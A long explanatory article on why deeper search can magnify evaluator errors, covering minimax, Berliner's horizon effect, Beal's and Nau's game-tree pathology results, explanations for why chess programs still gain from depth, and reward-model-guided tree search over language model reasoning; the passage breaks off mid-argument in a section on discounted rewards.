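# Why searching deeper can magnify the errors of an evaluator, from game trees to learned reward models

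## What does a depth-limited search ask of its evaluator?

A computer program using depth-limited search chooses an action by working out where each option leads, a set number of steps ahead, and scoring the situations it reaches. The scores come from an evaluator, which is any function that rates a situation without searching further from it. Chess programs have worked this way since the 1950s, and many systems built on large language models (programs that write text piece by piece) now use the same method to choose among draft answers or steps of reasoning. Looking further ahead usually improves the choice but can also make it worse, depending largely on where the evaluator's mistakes lie and how the search reaches them.

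### Game trees and minimax

A game tree shows every sequence of moves that can follow from a given position. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch to a new position, and the positions where the tree stops are its leaves. One move by one player is a ply, and the number of legal moves at a position is its branching factor. If the tree runs to the end of every possible game, a program needs no evaluator, because the rules determine whether each leaf is a win, a draw or a loss, and the program can work backwards from the leaves to find the best first move.

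Chess trees are far too large to search to the end of the game. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities and a 40-move game about 10^120. A machine checking one of these lines every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

In Nim, where players take matches from piles, a simple test on the pile sizes written in binary determines exactly whether the player to move has a won or a lost position. Because this test is a perfect evaluator, a program using it needs to look only one ply ahead for a move that leaves the opponent in a lost position. A program that can search every line to the end of the game needs no evaluator at all. Neither option is available in chess, so a chess program has to rely on a limited search and an approximate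 score.

Shannon proposed a score based on standard chess maxims. It counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 each for bishops and knights and 1 for a pawn, subtracts the opponent's total, and adds small corrections for weak pawns and the number of available moves. He called the sizes of these corrections rough estimates and warned that such maxims have only "a kind of statistical validity". The score that such a function gives a leaf is called the leaf's static evaluation.

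The minimax rule carries these scores back to the root. It takes the highest score at the program's own moves and the lowest at the opponent's, on the assumption that the opponent will choose whatever is worst for the program. Here is an invented tree two plies deep, with two moves for the program, two replies to each, and one wrong score.

| Program's move | Opponent's reply | True value | Evaluator's score |
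|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | +3 | +3 |
| A | A2 | +2 | +2 |
| B | B1 | +6 | +6 |
| B | B2 | −4 | +5 |

On the true values, A is worth +2 (the lower of 3 and 2) and B is worth −4, so the program should play A. The evaluator gets three of the four scores exactly right, but its one error raises B to +5 while A stays at +2, so the program plays B. The opponent answers B2, and the program ends up six points below what A would have guaranteed.

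The effect of an error depends heavily on which leaf is wrong. The error on B2 is nine points. The same error on B1 would raise its score to +15 but leave B at −4, because the opponent would never choose B1. An error of less than six points on B2 would also be harmless, since B would still rank below A. An underestimate can cause the same mistake as the original error. If A2 were scored at −5, the program would again prefer B.

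Minimax only compares scores, so any rescaling that keeps the leaves in the same order gives the same move. The evaluator's scores therefore don't have to be accurate, as long as they correctly order the leaves that decide a comparison. The harder requirement is that they do so at whatever positions the search stops on.

### The horizon effect

The depth at which the search stops is its horizon. A fixed horizon may fall halfway through an exchange of pieces. Shannon gave the example of a queen trade in which White has taken Black's queen and Black is about to take back. If the search stops between the two captures, White appears to be nine points ahead in a position that is really level. He advised applying the score only in "relatively quiescent" (quiet) positions and following forcing lines until they settle down.

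Programmers turned this into quiescence search, a second, narrower search that begins where the main one ends. Course notes for UC Irvine's *ICS 180, Winter 1999* (1999) describe the usual routine. The program scores the position as it stands, to represent the option of making no more captures. It then tries each capture, runs the same routine on the result from the other player's side, and keeps the best score it finds. The routine must end because the board runs out of pieces to take. Some programmers also include checks to the king, but the search may then never end, since checks can continue indefinitely.

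This fixes the problem with the queen trade but leaves a subtler one. Others had already run into it when Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, named it the horizon effect and traced it to an interaction between the static evaluation and the rules for ending the search.

In Berliner's best-known example, from *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), a program searches three plies in a position where a pawn is attacking a white bishop. *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020) gives the moves in modern notation. The bishop can retreat from a4 to b3, but Black then attacks it again by pushing a second pawn to c4, and it has no square left to go to. A human player can see at a glance that White will lose the bishop.

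The program starts by examining that retreat. White plays bishop to b3, Black plays pawn to c4, and White makes any move, which uses up the three plies. The quiescence search then finds that a pawn can take the bishop, and the line is correctly scored as a bishop down. Next the program tries first pushing a pawn of its own to e5, where it attacks a black knight. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight and the material is level, so Black does better to capture the pawn. White then retreats the bishop to b3, which again uses up the three plies. This time the quiescence search finds no capture that wins the bishop, because the move that traps it, the pawn push to c4, is not a capture. The program scores this line as only a pawn down, which is better than a bishop down, so it gives away the pawn.

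A move later the threat is still there, and the program does the same thing again but gives up more material. It trades a rook for a bishop so that the retreat to b3 again falls on the last ply. Berliner reported programs that did this for five or six moves in a row and went from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

The one defect of the evaluator in this example is that it overrates positions in which a quiet move is about to win a piece. Most positions are not like that, so the evaluator might look rather good on a sample of ordinary ones. But the search chooses the line with the best final score, and a line that uses delaying moves to end just before the piece is lost scores better than any line that includes the loss.

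Berliner also described the opposite error, the positive horizon effect, in which the program takes an advantage too early or creates one that will not last. In one of his positions, a white knight can reach a good central square, but Black can drive it away at once. A five-ply search misses this reply if White first trades pawns and then rooks. The trades use up four plies, so the knight arrives on the fifth, where the static evaluation scores it as well placed. Black drives it away on the next move, but by then White has made the pawn trade and cannot undo it.

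Searching deeper moves the horizon, but the program can still push a loss past it. As an early patch, Richard Greenblatt's chess program of the 1960s extended its chosen line by another two plies to check whether the advantage held up. This catches threats that take one move but misses those that take two. In an eight-ply example from the UC Irvine notes, Black again has a doomed bishop, and the program gives up pawns with check, each time delaying the capture beyond the search depth. In a 1992 encyclopedia article quoted by the Chess Programming Wiki, Tony Marsland still called the insertion of delaying moves an unresolved defect of chess programs. Berliner thought the cure was either to run the main search and the quiescence search under the same rules, or to keep a description of every threat the main search found and check for it again at the end.

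### From positions to partial answers

Language models solve problems by writing out their reasoning, and researchers have recast that writing as a path through a tree. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, give a compact version for mathematics problems. The state is the text so far, beginning with the question. An action is the next reasoning step, a chunk of text that ends in a marker. Taking the action appends the chunk to the text, with no element of chance in the result. A finished solution earns a reward of 1 if its answer is correct and its reasoning valid, and 0 otherwise. The value of a partial solution is then

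v(s) = r(s) + max over a of v(s followed by a),

which comes to 1 if some continuation leads to a correct solution and 0 if none does. A partial solution with value 1 is a viable prefix.

Unlike in chess, nobody can list all the possible next steps in a tree of text, so the program samples a handful from the language model and the tree contains only those. There is also no opponent. A chess move looks good only when every reply to it scores well, which is why the overestimate on B1 had no effect. In a tree of text, the program makes every choice itself, so a single overrated continuation is enough to make a whole branch look attractive. If we remove the opponent from the four-leaf example, the right choice is B1 at +6, but an evaluator that gave B2 a +7 would make the program choose B2, the worst leaf in the tree.

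The last difference is that checkmate settles the result of a chess game, whereas a program that reaches the end of a written solution usually has no way to confirm it, because the correct answer is what the program was looking for. In their survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider tree search most effective where a reliable final check exists, such as unit tests for code. Without such a check, the program needs its evaluator even for complete answers, so searching to the end does not eliminate evaluation error.

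That evaluator, which many papers call a verifier, is generally a reward model, a learned function that scores text. An outcome reward model scores complete answers. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) formally defines it as a function from a prompt and a finished response to a single number. A process reward model, or PRM, scores each intermediate step, so a program can use it before the answer is finished.

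The literature uses the term "step score" loosely. The score may measure whether the step itself is sound or how likely the solution so far is to end well, and the second meaning has two versions. Cinquin and colleagues define it as whether any continuation succeeds. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, trained their PRM on the results of running a language model onward from each step, so its scores estimate how often that particular model goes on to finish correctly. If the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts from some prefix, that prefix has a value of 1 under Cinquin's definition and about 0.01 under Snell's. The second number is probably more useful for a search that can try only a few continuations, though a low score there does not show that the prefix contains a mistake.

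The searches described here use a reward only to guide work on a single problem, without changing the language model's parameters. In training, "reward" refers to a signal used to change those parameters permanently. Wei and colleagues stress the distinction because the same word covers both uses.

### Four ways to search with a reward model

In best-of-N, the simplest method, the language model writes N complete answers independently and the program keeps the one with the highest score. If the evaluator is a PRM, the program must first reduce the step scores to one number by taking their minimum, product or average, or by using only the last step's score. Snell and colleagues use the last step's score. They also add up the scores of answers that reach the same final result and choose the result with the largest total, which they call best-of-N weighted.

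Step-level beam search selects earlier and repeatedly. In Snell and colleagues' version, the model proposes N first steps, the PRM scores them, and the program keeps the best N/M and samples M continuations from each, which brings the number back to N. With N = 16 and M = 4, it keeps 4 of 16 partial solutions in every round. The rounds continue until the solutions are finished or the program reaches their limit of 40 rounds.

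Lookahead rollouts change only how beam search scores a candidate. The model extends the candidate by up to k steps, always taking the most likely continuation, and the search uses the PRM's score at the end of that extension as the candidate's score. This is the closest analogue to searching deeper in chess, except that it follows one continuation per candidate where minimax would branch. Setting k = 0 is the same as ordinary beam search.

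Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) grows its tree unevenly. Each cycle descends from the root, favouring branches that have scored well but sometimes trying neglected ones. It then adds new steps at the leaf, plays out a solution from there (a rollout), and sends the resulting score back up the path. The rollout may run to the end or, as the *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) notes, to a set depth. Cinquin and colleagues back up the average PRM score of the finished solutions below each branch, while other versions take the maximum. This choice affects what the search needs from its evaluator, because an average depends on how large the scores are. An evaluator that ranks every leaf correctly but exaggerates one score can therefore mislead the search, which could not happen with minimax.

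Snell and colleagues regard their lookahead search as a special case of MCTS with the random exploration removed. They argue that exploration is mostly useful for learning an evaluator, and theirs is already trained. That seems fair for a fixed PRM that is roughly right. But exploration also gives a search some chance to return to a branch the PRM scored too low, and their version lacks that chance.

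### What "more search" can mean

"More search" can refer to at least three ways of spending extra computation. A program can look more moves ahead before it scores anything, score more candidates for the same choice, or repeat the choice over more steps, each time building on what it kept before.

In an exhaustive game tree, a program cannot score positions closer to the end of the game without also scoring many more of them. A tree with b options at each of d moves has b^d leaves. With 30 legal moves at each turn, two plies give 900 leaves and six give 729 million, which is where Shannon got his figure of about 10^9 evaluations for three moves by each side. Alpha-beta pruning, a standard shortcut, skips leaves that cannot affect the result, but it returns the same value as scoring them all, so a six-ply choice still rests on hundreds of thousands of times as many leaves as a two-ply choice.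 Scoring later positions tends to help, but scoring more of them gives the evaluator many more opportunities to be wrong about a leaf that matters, and picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to pick an inflated one.

Searches over text can pull the three apart.

| Procedure | Steps ahead before scoring | Candidates compared at one choice | Successive choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax to depth d | d plies | b^d leaves, through minima and maxima | one per move played |
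| Best-of-N | the whole answer | N | one |
| Step-level beam search | none beyond the candidate step | N | one per step |
| Lookahead rollouts | up to k | N | one per step |
| MCTS | to the end of the rollout | grows with the number of cycles | many, revised every cycle |

Raising N in best-of-N only adds candidates. A longer problem under beam search adds successive choices and leaves the other two columns unchanged. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, built a search that can run as either procedure or as something in between. Its settings control how many partial solutions to keep, how many continuations to try from each, and how many steps to write between calls to the verifier, which they call g. The search is beam search when g = 1 and best-of-N when g equals the length of a full solution. A solution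 of L steps goes through about L/g rounds of selection, so a 12-step solution goes through twelve rounds at g = 1 and three at g = 4.

With a fixed sampling budget, a deeper search must consider fewer candidates. Snell and colleagues count a search with N candidates and k steps of lookahead as N × (k + 1) samples, because each candidate requires k extra steps at each round. With their largest budget, 256 samples, plain beam search can carry 256 candidates, while a search that looks three steps ahead can carry only 64. Comparing the two at the same budget changes both the depth and the number of candidates, so if the deeper search does worse, the result alone doesn't show which change was responsible.

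## How can looking further ahead make a choice worse?

Chess programs of the 1970s won more games when they searched deeper, but nobody had proved that this must happen. In *Quality of Decision Versus Depth of Search on Game Trees*, Nau (1979) investigated when searching n + 1 levels beats searching n, and showed that on a large class of game trees it does not. Donald Beal independently reached a similar result and published it in 1980. *The Nature of Minimax Search* (Beal, 1999) reprints that analysis, including his remark that the outcome was "disappointing", since he had hoped to show that search reduces errors.

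Beal calculated how often the value that minimax carries up to a position is wrong, while Nau calculated how often a program relying on such values picks a correct move. Both studied games without draws, in which each position is a forced win for one side, and both assumed that the evaluator's errors are random and independent from one position to the next.

### Errors that grow on the way up the tree

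Take a tree with two moves at every position. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. It is lost if both moves lead to positions that the opponent wins. Suppose a share k of the positions at some level are lost, and neighbouring positions have nothing to do with each other. The chance that both moves lead to won positions is then (1 − k)^2, so this is the share of lost positions one ply higher. Beal wanted the same mix at every level so that he could apply the effect of one ply repeatedly. That requires

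k = (1 − k)^2,

which gives k = 0.382. So 38.2% of positions are lost and 61.8% are won.

Now let the evaluator mistake a lost position for a won one with probability L, and a won position for a lost one with probability W. One ply higher, a lost position has two moves, and both lead to positions the opponent wins. Minimax gives it the right value only if the evaluator scores both of them correctly, so the new error rate for lost positions is

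L' = 1 − (1 − W)^2 = 2W − W^2.

Won positions have some protection. In 23.6% of them both moves win, and minimax goes wrong only if the evaluator misjudges both results. The other 76.4% have a single winning move. There the value comes out wrong if the evaluator misses the winning move and correctly rejects the other one. Together these give

W' = 0.236 L^2 + 0.764 L(1 − W).

Starting from an evaluator that is wrong 10% of the time on both kinds of position, the two formulas produce the following error rates.

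| Plies above the scored positions | Lost positions misjudged (L) | Won positions misjudged (W) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 19.0% | 7.1% | 11.7% |
| 2 | 13.7% | 14.3% | 14.1% |
| 3 | 26.6% | 9.4% | 16.0% |
| 4 | 18.0% | 20.1% | 19.3% |

The average error, which weights the two error rates by 0.382 and 0.618, nearly doubles in four plies, even though minimax applies the rules of the game perfectly and the evaluator is as accurate at the bottom of a deep tree as at the bottom of a shallow one. The reason is clearest at the first ply, where the error rate for lost positions almost doubles because judging each one correctly now requires two correct scores. The error rate for won positions falls by only about three percentage points, since most won positions have only one winning move.

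Beal simplified the calculation by assuming that errors are so rare that two never occur among the moves from the same position. The error rate then grows at each ply by a constant factor that depends on the branching factor.

| Moves per position | Growth in error per ply |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.24 |
| 5 | 1.62 |
| 10 | 1.97 |
| 20 | 2.37 |
| 40 | 2.82 |

At these rates, if an evaluator is wrong on one position in 10,000, the backed-up values will be wrong 1% of the time after about 22 plies of search in a tree with two moves per position, and after about seven plies in a tree with ten. A search with a very accurate evaluator could therefore go deep into a narrow tree before the errors became noticeable. Nau and colleagues returned to the subject in 2010 and also found the effect strongest with many moves per position, according to *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022).

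The derivation makes two independence assumptions. The weights 0.236 and 0.764 and the equation for k rely on the true values of neighbouring positions being independent. The terms 2W − W^2, L^2 and L(1 − W) also rely on the evaluator's errors on those positions being independent. Without that second assumption, the doubling at lost positions can disappear. If the evaluator always misjudged either both or neither of two neighbouring won positions, a lost position would no longer have two separate chances of being misjudged. L' would then equal W, and the 19% in the table would be 10%, though errors would still pass up the tree.

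Beal knew that chess programs gained from searching deeper, so he took the result as a sign that his model had left something out, and he listed six possible explanations. One was that errors might be linked to true values. Another was that his model allowed only two values, while a real evaluator has many. He also suspected that he might be measuring the wrong thing, because a program can choose a move without knowing what the position is worth.

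### From wrong values to wrong moves

A search can compute the correct backed-up value for a position and still choose the wrong move. Suppose a position has one winning move and one losing move, and the evaluator mistakes each for the other. Minimax still correctly values the position as a win, but the program plays the losing move. The two errors cancel in Beal's count, but a count of correct decisions would include the move as an error. A program can also choose the right move from wrong values if those values keep the moves in the right order.

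The same recurrence can give the chance of a correct decision. Consider a position with one winning and one losing move, since nothing depends on the choice if both win or both lose. The program chooses correctly if the search judges both resulting positions correctly. If it misjudges exactly one, the two moves look equally good and the program has to guess. The chance of a correct choice is therefore

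(1 − L)(1 − W) + ½[L(1 − W) + W(1 − L)] = 1 − (L + W)/2.

A one-ply search compares the evaluator's own scores and chooses correctly 90% of the time. Deeper searches compare backed-up values, taken from successive rows of the first table. They choose correctly 86.9% of the time at two plies, 86.0% at three, 82.0% at four and 81.0% at five. At ten plies they are right about 63% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. Decisions in this model get worse with depth, but not at the same rate as the values. Going from two plies to three raises the average error of the compared values from 11.7% to 14.1% but lowers the share of correct decisions by less than one percentage point.

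Nau proved that the decline can go all the way to guessing. Nau, in *Pathology on Game Trees* (1980), used trees with a more regular structure than Beal's. Whenever the choice matters, the player to move has exactly m correct moves and n incorrect ones, so a random choice is correct with probability m/(m + n). The evaluator gives each position a whole-number score from 0 to some maximum. Its errors are independent and follow the same distribution everywhere, with the scores for positions won by one side mirroring those for positions won by the other. Write D(d) for the chance that a search to depth d chooses a correct move. The theorem states that

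D(d) → m/(m + n) as d → ∞

for almost every such distribution of scores and for all but finitely many combinations of m and n. "Almost every" leaves room for exceptions, but they are so special that a distribution picked at random has no chance of being one. In the simplest tree, with one correct move and one incorrect one, Nau plotted the results for five different evaluators, and all five approached 50%.

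The theorem covers only searches that stop before the end of the game. It also describes a limit, so it doesn't give the depth at which a particular program would start to play worse. It does show that more information doesn't always help. Nau had already pointed out in his thesis that the extra scores are estimates, and that on some trees the real information gets "lost in errors and noise".

As the search deepens, it loses information because every move at the root becomes more likely to receive the same backed-up value, which leaves the program choosing at random. In the two-move tree above, the evaluator marks 40.6% of positions as lost, slightly more than the true 38.2%. At each ply up, minimax turns a share k of lost positions into (1 − k)^2. A share of 38.2% stays constant under this rule, but any small deviation from it grows. One ply higher, the share that minimax marks as lost is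 35.3%, then 41.8%, 33.9% and 43.8%. Sixteen plies up it marks 93% of positions as lost, and at the next ply fewer than 1%. By then the search gives nearly every position at a given level the same value, whatever its true value, and searching deeper only switches that shared value between a win and a loss.

*Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (Nau, 1983) proves a broader theorem that does not require errors to be independent. The scores of positions at the same level may depend on one another, as long as knowing the other scores never divides a position's chance of getting the top score by more than a fixed factor p. If every position has at least a probability c of getting the top score, and c/p exceeds a threshold set by the branching factor, the chance that all the moves at the root tie goes to 1 as the search deepens. The threshold is 0.382 for two moves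 per position, and Nau's table puts it at 0.165 for ten and 0.081 for thirty, so top scores can be rarer in wider trees. The condition is still quite demanding, since even hopeless positions must sometimes get the highest possible score, but Nau also found pathology in a game whose evaluator never gives hopeless positions that score.

### Pearl's board-splitting game

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, designed that game to study how efficiently programs search, rather than to make deep search look bad. Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, describes the rules. The players start with a square board divided into small squares, each randomly given a 1 or a 0. The first player cuts the board in half vertically and throws one half away. The second cuts the remaining piece in half horizontally and throws one half away. They continue in turn until one square is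 left. If it contains a 1, the player who made the last cut wins. Otherwise, the opponent wins.

Each square contains a 1 with probability 0.382, the same number as in Beal's tree and for a similar reason. On a big board, a larger share of 1s would almost always give the last player a forced win, and a smaller share almost never would. The game also meets the assumption that neighbouring positions are unrelated, because the two halves of a board share no squares.

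Nau used the number of 1s left on the board as his evaluator. More 1s should favour the last player, and he noted that this can be proved. Some readers of his earlier work had suggested that chess escapes pathology because its evaluators improve toward the end of the game, so a deeper search relies on better scores. Experts on chess programs told Nau that chess evaluators do not improve this way. The count in Pearl's game does become much more reliable as the board shrinks, so he could use it to test whether such improvement helps avoid pathology.

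Nau calculated the exact chance of a correct decision for positions with up to 15 moves left. His results for positions with ten moves left, which correspond to a board of 1,024 squares, are typical of the larger games.

| Search depth | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% |
| 2 | 66.6% |
| 3 | 66.3% |
| 4 | 65.8% |
| 5 | 65.8% |
| 6 | 65.0% |
| 7 | 65.6% |
| 8 | 58.1% |
| 9 | 100% |

The most striking row is depth 8, where the search scores boards with two cuts left to make. The evaluator is very good on these boards. A program that has three moves left and compares them directly chooses correctly 94.7% of the time. But when minimax carries scores of the same quality up through seven more plies, the program does worse than if it had counted the 1s after its own first move. A search one ply deeper plays perfectly, because with two squares left the last player wins if either contains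 a 1, so the count determines the result.

Nau also simulated 3,200 random games for each number of moves from 3 to 14, and the results agreed with his calculations to within 4%. Deeper search did tend to help with seven or fewer moves left, at least when each move cut the board in two. In his 1983 simulations, Nau let a move cut the board into more pieces, and the extra options were enough to make deeper search harmful with seven moves left. He scored these games by comparing one winning move with one losing move, so guessing again earns 50%. With two pieces per cut, correct decisions rose from 76.2% at depth 1 to 81.1% at depth 5, but with five pieces per cut they fell from 59.4% to 53.8% over the same depths.

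In *On the nature of pathology in game searching* (1983), Pearl studied how quickly an evaluator must improve for deeper search to help. As Nau reports the result, for a certain class of games and a wide class of evaluators, the error must fall by more than 50% with each additional ply of search. An evaluator can improve a great deal over a game and still fall short of that rate. In the board-splitting game, the share of wrong choices made by comparing counts directly falls from 32.5% with ten moves left to 5.3% with three, but each step reduces it by only 8% to 46%. The comparison is rough, because wrong choices are not quite the same as wrong scores, but it fits the pattern in Nau's table.

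The 50% figure comes from the games Pearl analysed and shouldn't be treated as a general constant. Beal's growth factors imply that the break-even rate depends on the number of moves per position. With two moves, the error grows by a factor of 1.24 per ply, so the evaluator's error would have to fall by 19% per ply to cancel that growth. With ten moves it would have to fall by 49%, and with forty by about 65%. Halving the error at every ply would be hard for an evaluator, since less than 2% of the original error would remain after six plies.

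Researchers disagreed about what this meant for ordinary games. Kaindl's *Minimaxing Theory and Practice* (1988) quotes Pearl as calling error amplification "an established fact". Pearl thought that other processes were hiding it in games where deeper search helps. Kaindl replied that the effect comes from assuming that positions are independent, which is unrealistic for chess, where neighbouring positions share most of their pieces. Luštrek, in *Pathology in heuristic search* (2008), kept Beal's independent positions but gave them real-number values with random errors, and the pathology disappeared.

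## Why do chess programs and most real games gain from depth?

In the early 1980s Ken Thompson played versions of his chess machine Belle against each other that differed only in how deeply they searched. An extra ply added roughly 200 rating points, enough for the deeper version to score about 75% in a match, though the gain shrank as both versions searched deeper. In later self-play experiments with other programs, the gains also shrank with depth but stayed positive. According to *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018), programs for all the popular games have almost always played better when they searched deeper.

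Real games must therefore break at least one assumption behind Beal's and Nau's results. Researchers have proposed several candidates, some of which explain more than others.

### Similar neighbours

Two chess positions one move apart share nearly all their pieces, so a player who is winning in one is usually winning in the other. Researchers call this local similarity. Nau (1983) recounts a comparison of two closely related classes of games, only one of which was pathological. In the pathological class, Pearl's board-splitting game, each final square gets its value independently. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* describes Nau's alternative, which gives each move a value and decides the winner by adding up the values of the moves played. Lines of play that differ only in their last few moves then tend to have the same winner, and that similarity was enough to remove the pathology.

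The win-loss recurrence can be used to estimate how much similarity is needed for deeper search to reduce errors. Suppose every position has b moves and errors are rare. As in Beal's two-move tree, minimax values a lost position correctly only if all the scores below it are right, so the error rate for lost positions is about b times the rate for won positions one ply down. Won positions have a significant chance of being misjudged only if they have a single winning move. If a share s of them do, their error rate is about s times the rate for lost positions one ply down. Over two plies, either rate therefore changes by a factor of b × s, and errors shrink toward zero with depth if s is below 1/b. In Beal's two-move tree, s is 0.764, so errors grow by a factor of 1.53 every two plies, or 1.24 per ply.

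Levene and Fenner, in *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees with Random Leaf Values*, attribute the same threshold to Schrüfer, who proved that deeper search reduces errors if the chance of having only one good move is less than 1/b. With 30 legal moves, this condition holds if fewer than one won position in 30 has only one good move.

Chess may well fail this test. The Monte Carlo study measured the critical rate of a position, the share of alternatives to a winning move that would give the opponent the win. It used 20-ply searches by Stockfish, a strong chess program, to decide who was winning, and ignored draws. In about 40–50% of the sampled positions the critical rate was above 0.9, which means that a position with 30 legal moves would have at most three winning ones. Many of these positions presumably have only one winning move. So similarity between the true values of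 neighbouring positions probably isn't enough to explain why chess programs gain from depth.

An evaluator can also make the same mistakes at neighbouring positions. Sadikov and colleagues studied the endgame of king and rook against king, where exact values are known. According to a summary by Zuckerman and colleagues, Sadikov's group found that deeper search made the backed-up values less accurate but could still improve the choice of moves. They explained that the evaluator's bias was much the same at all the positions where the search stopped, so the moves kept their order. For example, if every score is two points too high, minimax still finds the best move. This supports Beal's suspicion that he was measuring the wrong thing, at least when the errors have a common cause.

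### Early endings and better scores near the end

Pearl doubted that neighbouring positions in real games were similar enough to explain why the pathology doesn't appear. He pointed instead to traps, which are moves that end the game abruptly. A program can score a checkmate exactly, and a deeper search reaches more of them.

If such endings were scattered evenly through the tree, they would need to make up 19% of the positions at every ply with two moves per position, and about 65% with forty, just to stop errors from growing at the rates Beal calculated. Real traps can have a larger effect even when they are rarer, because they occur where someone has blundered. One forced checkmate settles a position however badly the evaluator scores the other moves. This explanation is plausible for chess, but less so for games that rarely end early.

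Better evaluation near the end of play was not enough to make deeper search help in Pearl's game. However, an evaluator can make fewer win-loss mistakes deeper in the tree even if its scores are no more precise there.

### Scores with many values

Luštrek, Matjaž Gams and Ivan Bratko found that pathology vanished when they replaced Beal's wins and losses with real numbers. They explained this by the limited amount that one move changes a position's value. If the game is level at the root, positions a few plies away are still close to level, while positions much further down may be clearly won or lost. Suppose the evaluator's noise has a standard deviation of one pawn. It will score a position worth +0.2 pawns as losing 42% of the time, but a position worth +3 only about once in 740 cases. The noise is the same at every depth, but a deeper search relies on positions whose winner is easier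 to identify. On this account, Beal's unrealistic assumption was that the evaluator is equally likely to confuse a win with a loss in every position.

Taking a maximum or minimum of noisy scores can also reduce the noise. Luštrek's *Minimax Pathology and Real-Number Minimax Model* analyses a simplified case in which each pair of sibling positions has true values one point apart and the noise has a standard deviation of one point. Comparing two such positions directly gives the wrong order 24% of the time. One ply higher, each parent's score is the larger of two noisy scores, with a standard deviation of only 0.87 points. If the parents' true values are also one point apart, comparing them gives the wrong order about 21% of the time. The maximum is about 0.2 points too high on average, but this does not affect the comparison here because both parents get the same increase.

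The calculation assumes that the gap between siblings stays at one point all the way up the tree. That is a strong assumption, since minimax discards the highest scores at the opponent's moves and the lowest at the program's own. Luštrek (2007) explains in *Patologija v hevrističnih preiskovalnih algoritmih* that this narrows the range of remaining values. If the evaluator has only a few possible scores, just two may be left after enough plies, and the tree then behaves like a pathological win-loss tree. The range narrows faster when there are more moves per position and more slowly when neighbours are similar.

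Luštrek also simulated trees with real-number values in which each new position's value varies around its parent's, so nearby positions have similar values. He built 10,000 trees with two moves per position and 1,000 with five, and added noise to each tree's leaves in ten different ways. The share of wrong moves fell as the search went from one ply to ten. Pathology returned when he confined all values to less than three standard deviations from zero, where one standard deviation is the typical change in value from a single move, because the values no longer had enough room to spread out.

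To compare the model with chess, Luštrek took 450,000 positions visited by the program Crafty and calculated the differences between each position's static evaluation and those of the positions one move later. The differences clustered around zero in roughly a bell curve, and 98% lay between about −1.1 and +1.3 points. So the evaluator's scores do change gradually from move to move. But Luštrek compared the scores with one another, not with the true values, so we can't infer from this how the evaluator's errors behave.

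### Putting the factors together

Nau, Luštrek and colleagues varied three of these factors together in artificial game trees in *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010): the branching factor, local similarity and granularity, which is the number of different scores an evaluator can give. They measured pathology by dividing the share of correct decisions at one depth by the share at the next, so a result above 1 means the extra ply made decisions worse. Pathology was more common and more severe with many moves per position, few possible scores and little similarity between neighbouring positions.

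The study by Nau and colleagues also reconciled two seemingly competing explanations by treating both as special cases of local similarity. Bratko and Gams had found that minimax reduces error if enough positions in the tree have unusually reliable scores. Nau had found that pathology can disappear when different sequences of moves lead to the same position.

In two chess endgames, researchers found that deeper search helped overall, but 5.5% to 9.2% of positions were pathological. The stronger exception was kalah, an African board game in which players move seeds around a row of pits. It was the first real game in which researchers found pathology throughout play, which appeared when players had enough moves available at each turn. However, Nau and colleagues had modified the rules to make the experiments easier.

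Some local pathology is probably unavoidable. Zuckerman and colleagues argue that it occurs in every game both sides can win, because every such game has positions in which all moves lose, and a one-ply search misjudges these positions more often than the evaluator does directly. The error is harmless at the losing position itself, where all moves are equally bad, but minimax can carry the wrong value up to an earlier position and lead the program to choose a bad move there. Searching deeper can therefore improve a program's play on average and still worsen it in some positions.

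### Random scores at the leaves

None of these explanations accounts for a gain from depth when the evaluator contains no information about the position. Beal and Smith (1994) had a chess program score its leaves with random numbers. At one ply this amounts to choosing a move at random, but the program's strength rose rapidly as it searched deeper.

Searching with random scores indirectly measures how many options each player has. Suppose White can make one move that leaves Black two replies or another that leaves Black ten, and the program gives each of the twelve resulting positions a random score. Minimax rates each of White's moves by its lowest-scoring reply. The lowest of the twelve scores is equally likely to fall on any position, so there is a 10/12 (83%) chance that it falls among the ten replies and the program prefers the move that leaves Black two. One ply deeper, White chooses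 the highest score, so the search also favours lines that leave White with many moves.

Having more choices than the opponent tends to go with winning at chess, and a move that gives check sharply limits the replies. Levene and Fenner proved that if one move leaves Black no more options than another at every later turn, and leaves White no fewer, then random minimax is at least as likely to choose the first move. They also found that this condition doesn't guarantee that searching deeper will help. To prove that it helps, they had to assume that good moves keep a large enough advantage in options deeper in the tree, and even then the search must go at least two plies deeper.

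This points to another weakness in the early models. Beal and Nau gave every position the same number of moves, so random scores could not favour any move over another. Levene and Fenner cite a result that pathology disappears when the number of moves varies in a particular random way, and they suspect that uniform trees were part of the cause. The same effect means that better play at greater depth doesn't prove that the evaluator is good, since random scores would have produced some of the improvement.

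The effect also occurs in games without an opponent. *Randomised Evaluations in Single Agent Search* reports that adding random noise to the leaf scores can considerably improve play in a sliding-tile puzzle. The program makes every choice in the puzzle, so noise favors branches with more leaves, which may be useful if those branches offer more ways to recover.

### A guarantee when the future counts for less

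A standard argument about sequences of decisions gives conditions under which looking ahead limits the damage from a bad evaluator. Suppose an agent earns a reward at each step, and a reward t steps away is multiplied by g^t, where g is below 1. The evaluator estimates the total discounted reward from a state onward, with an error of at most e. For every sequence of d actions, the agent uses the exact rules to add up the discounted rewards, then adds g^d times the evaluator's score for the final state. It takes the first action of the best sequence and then searches again.

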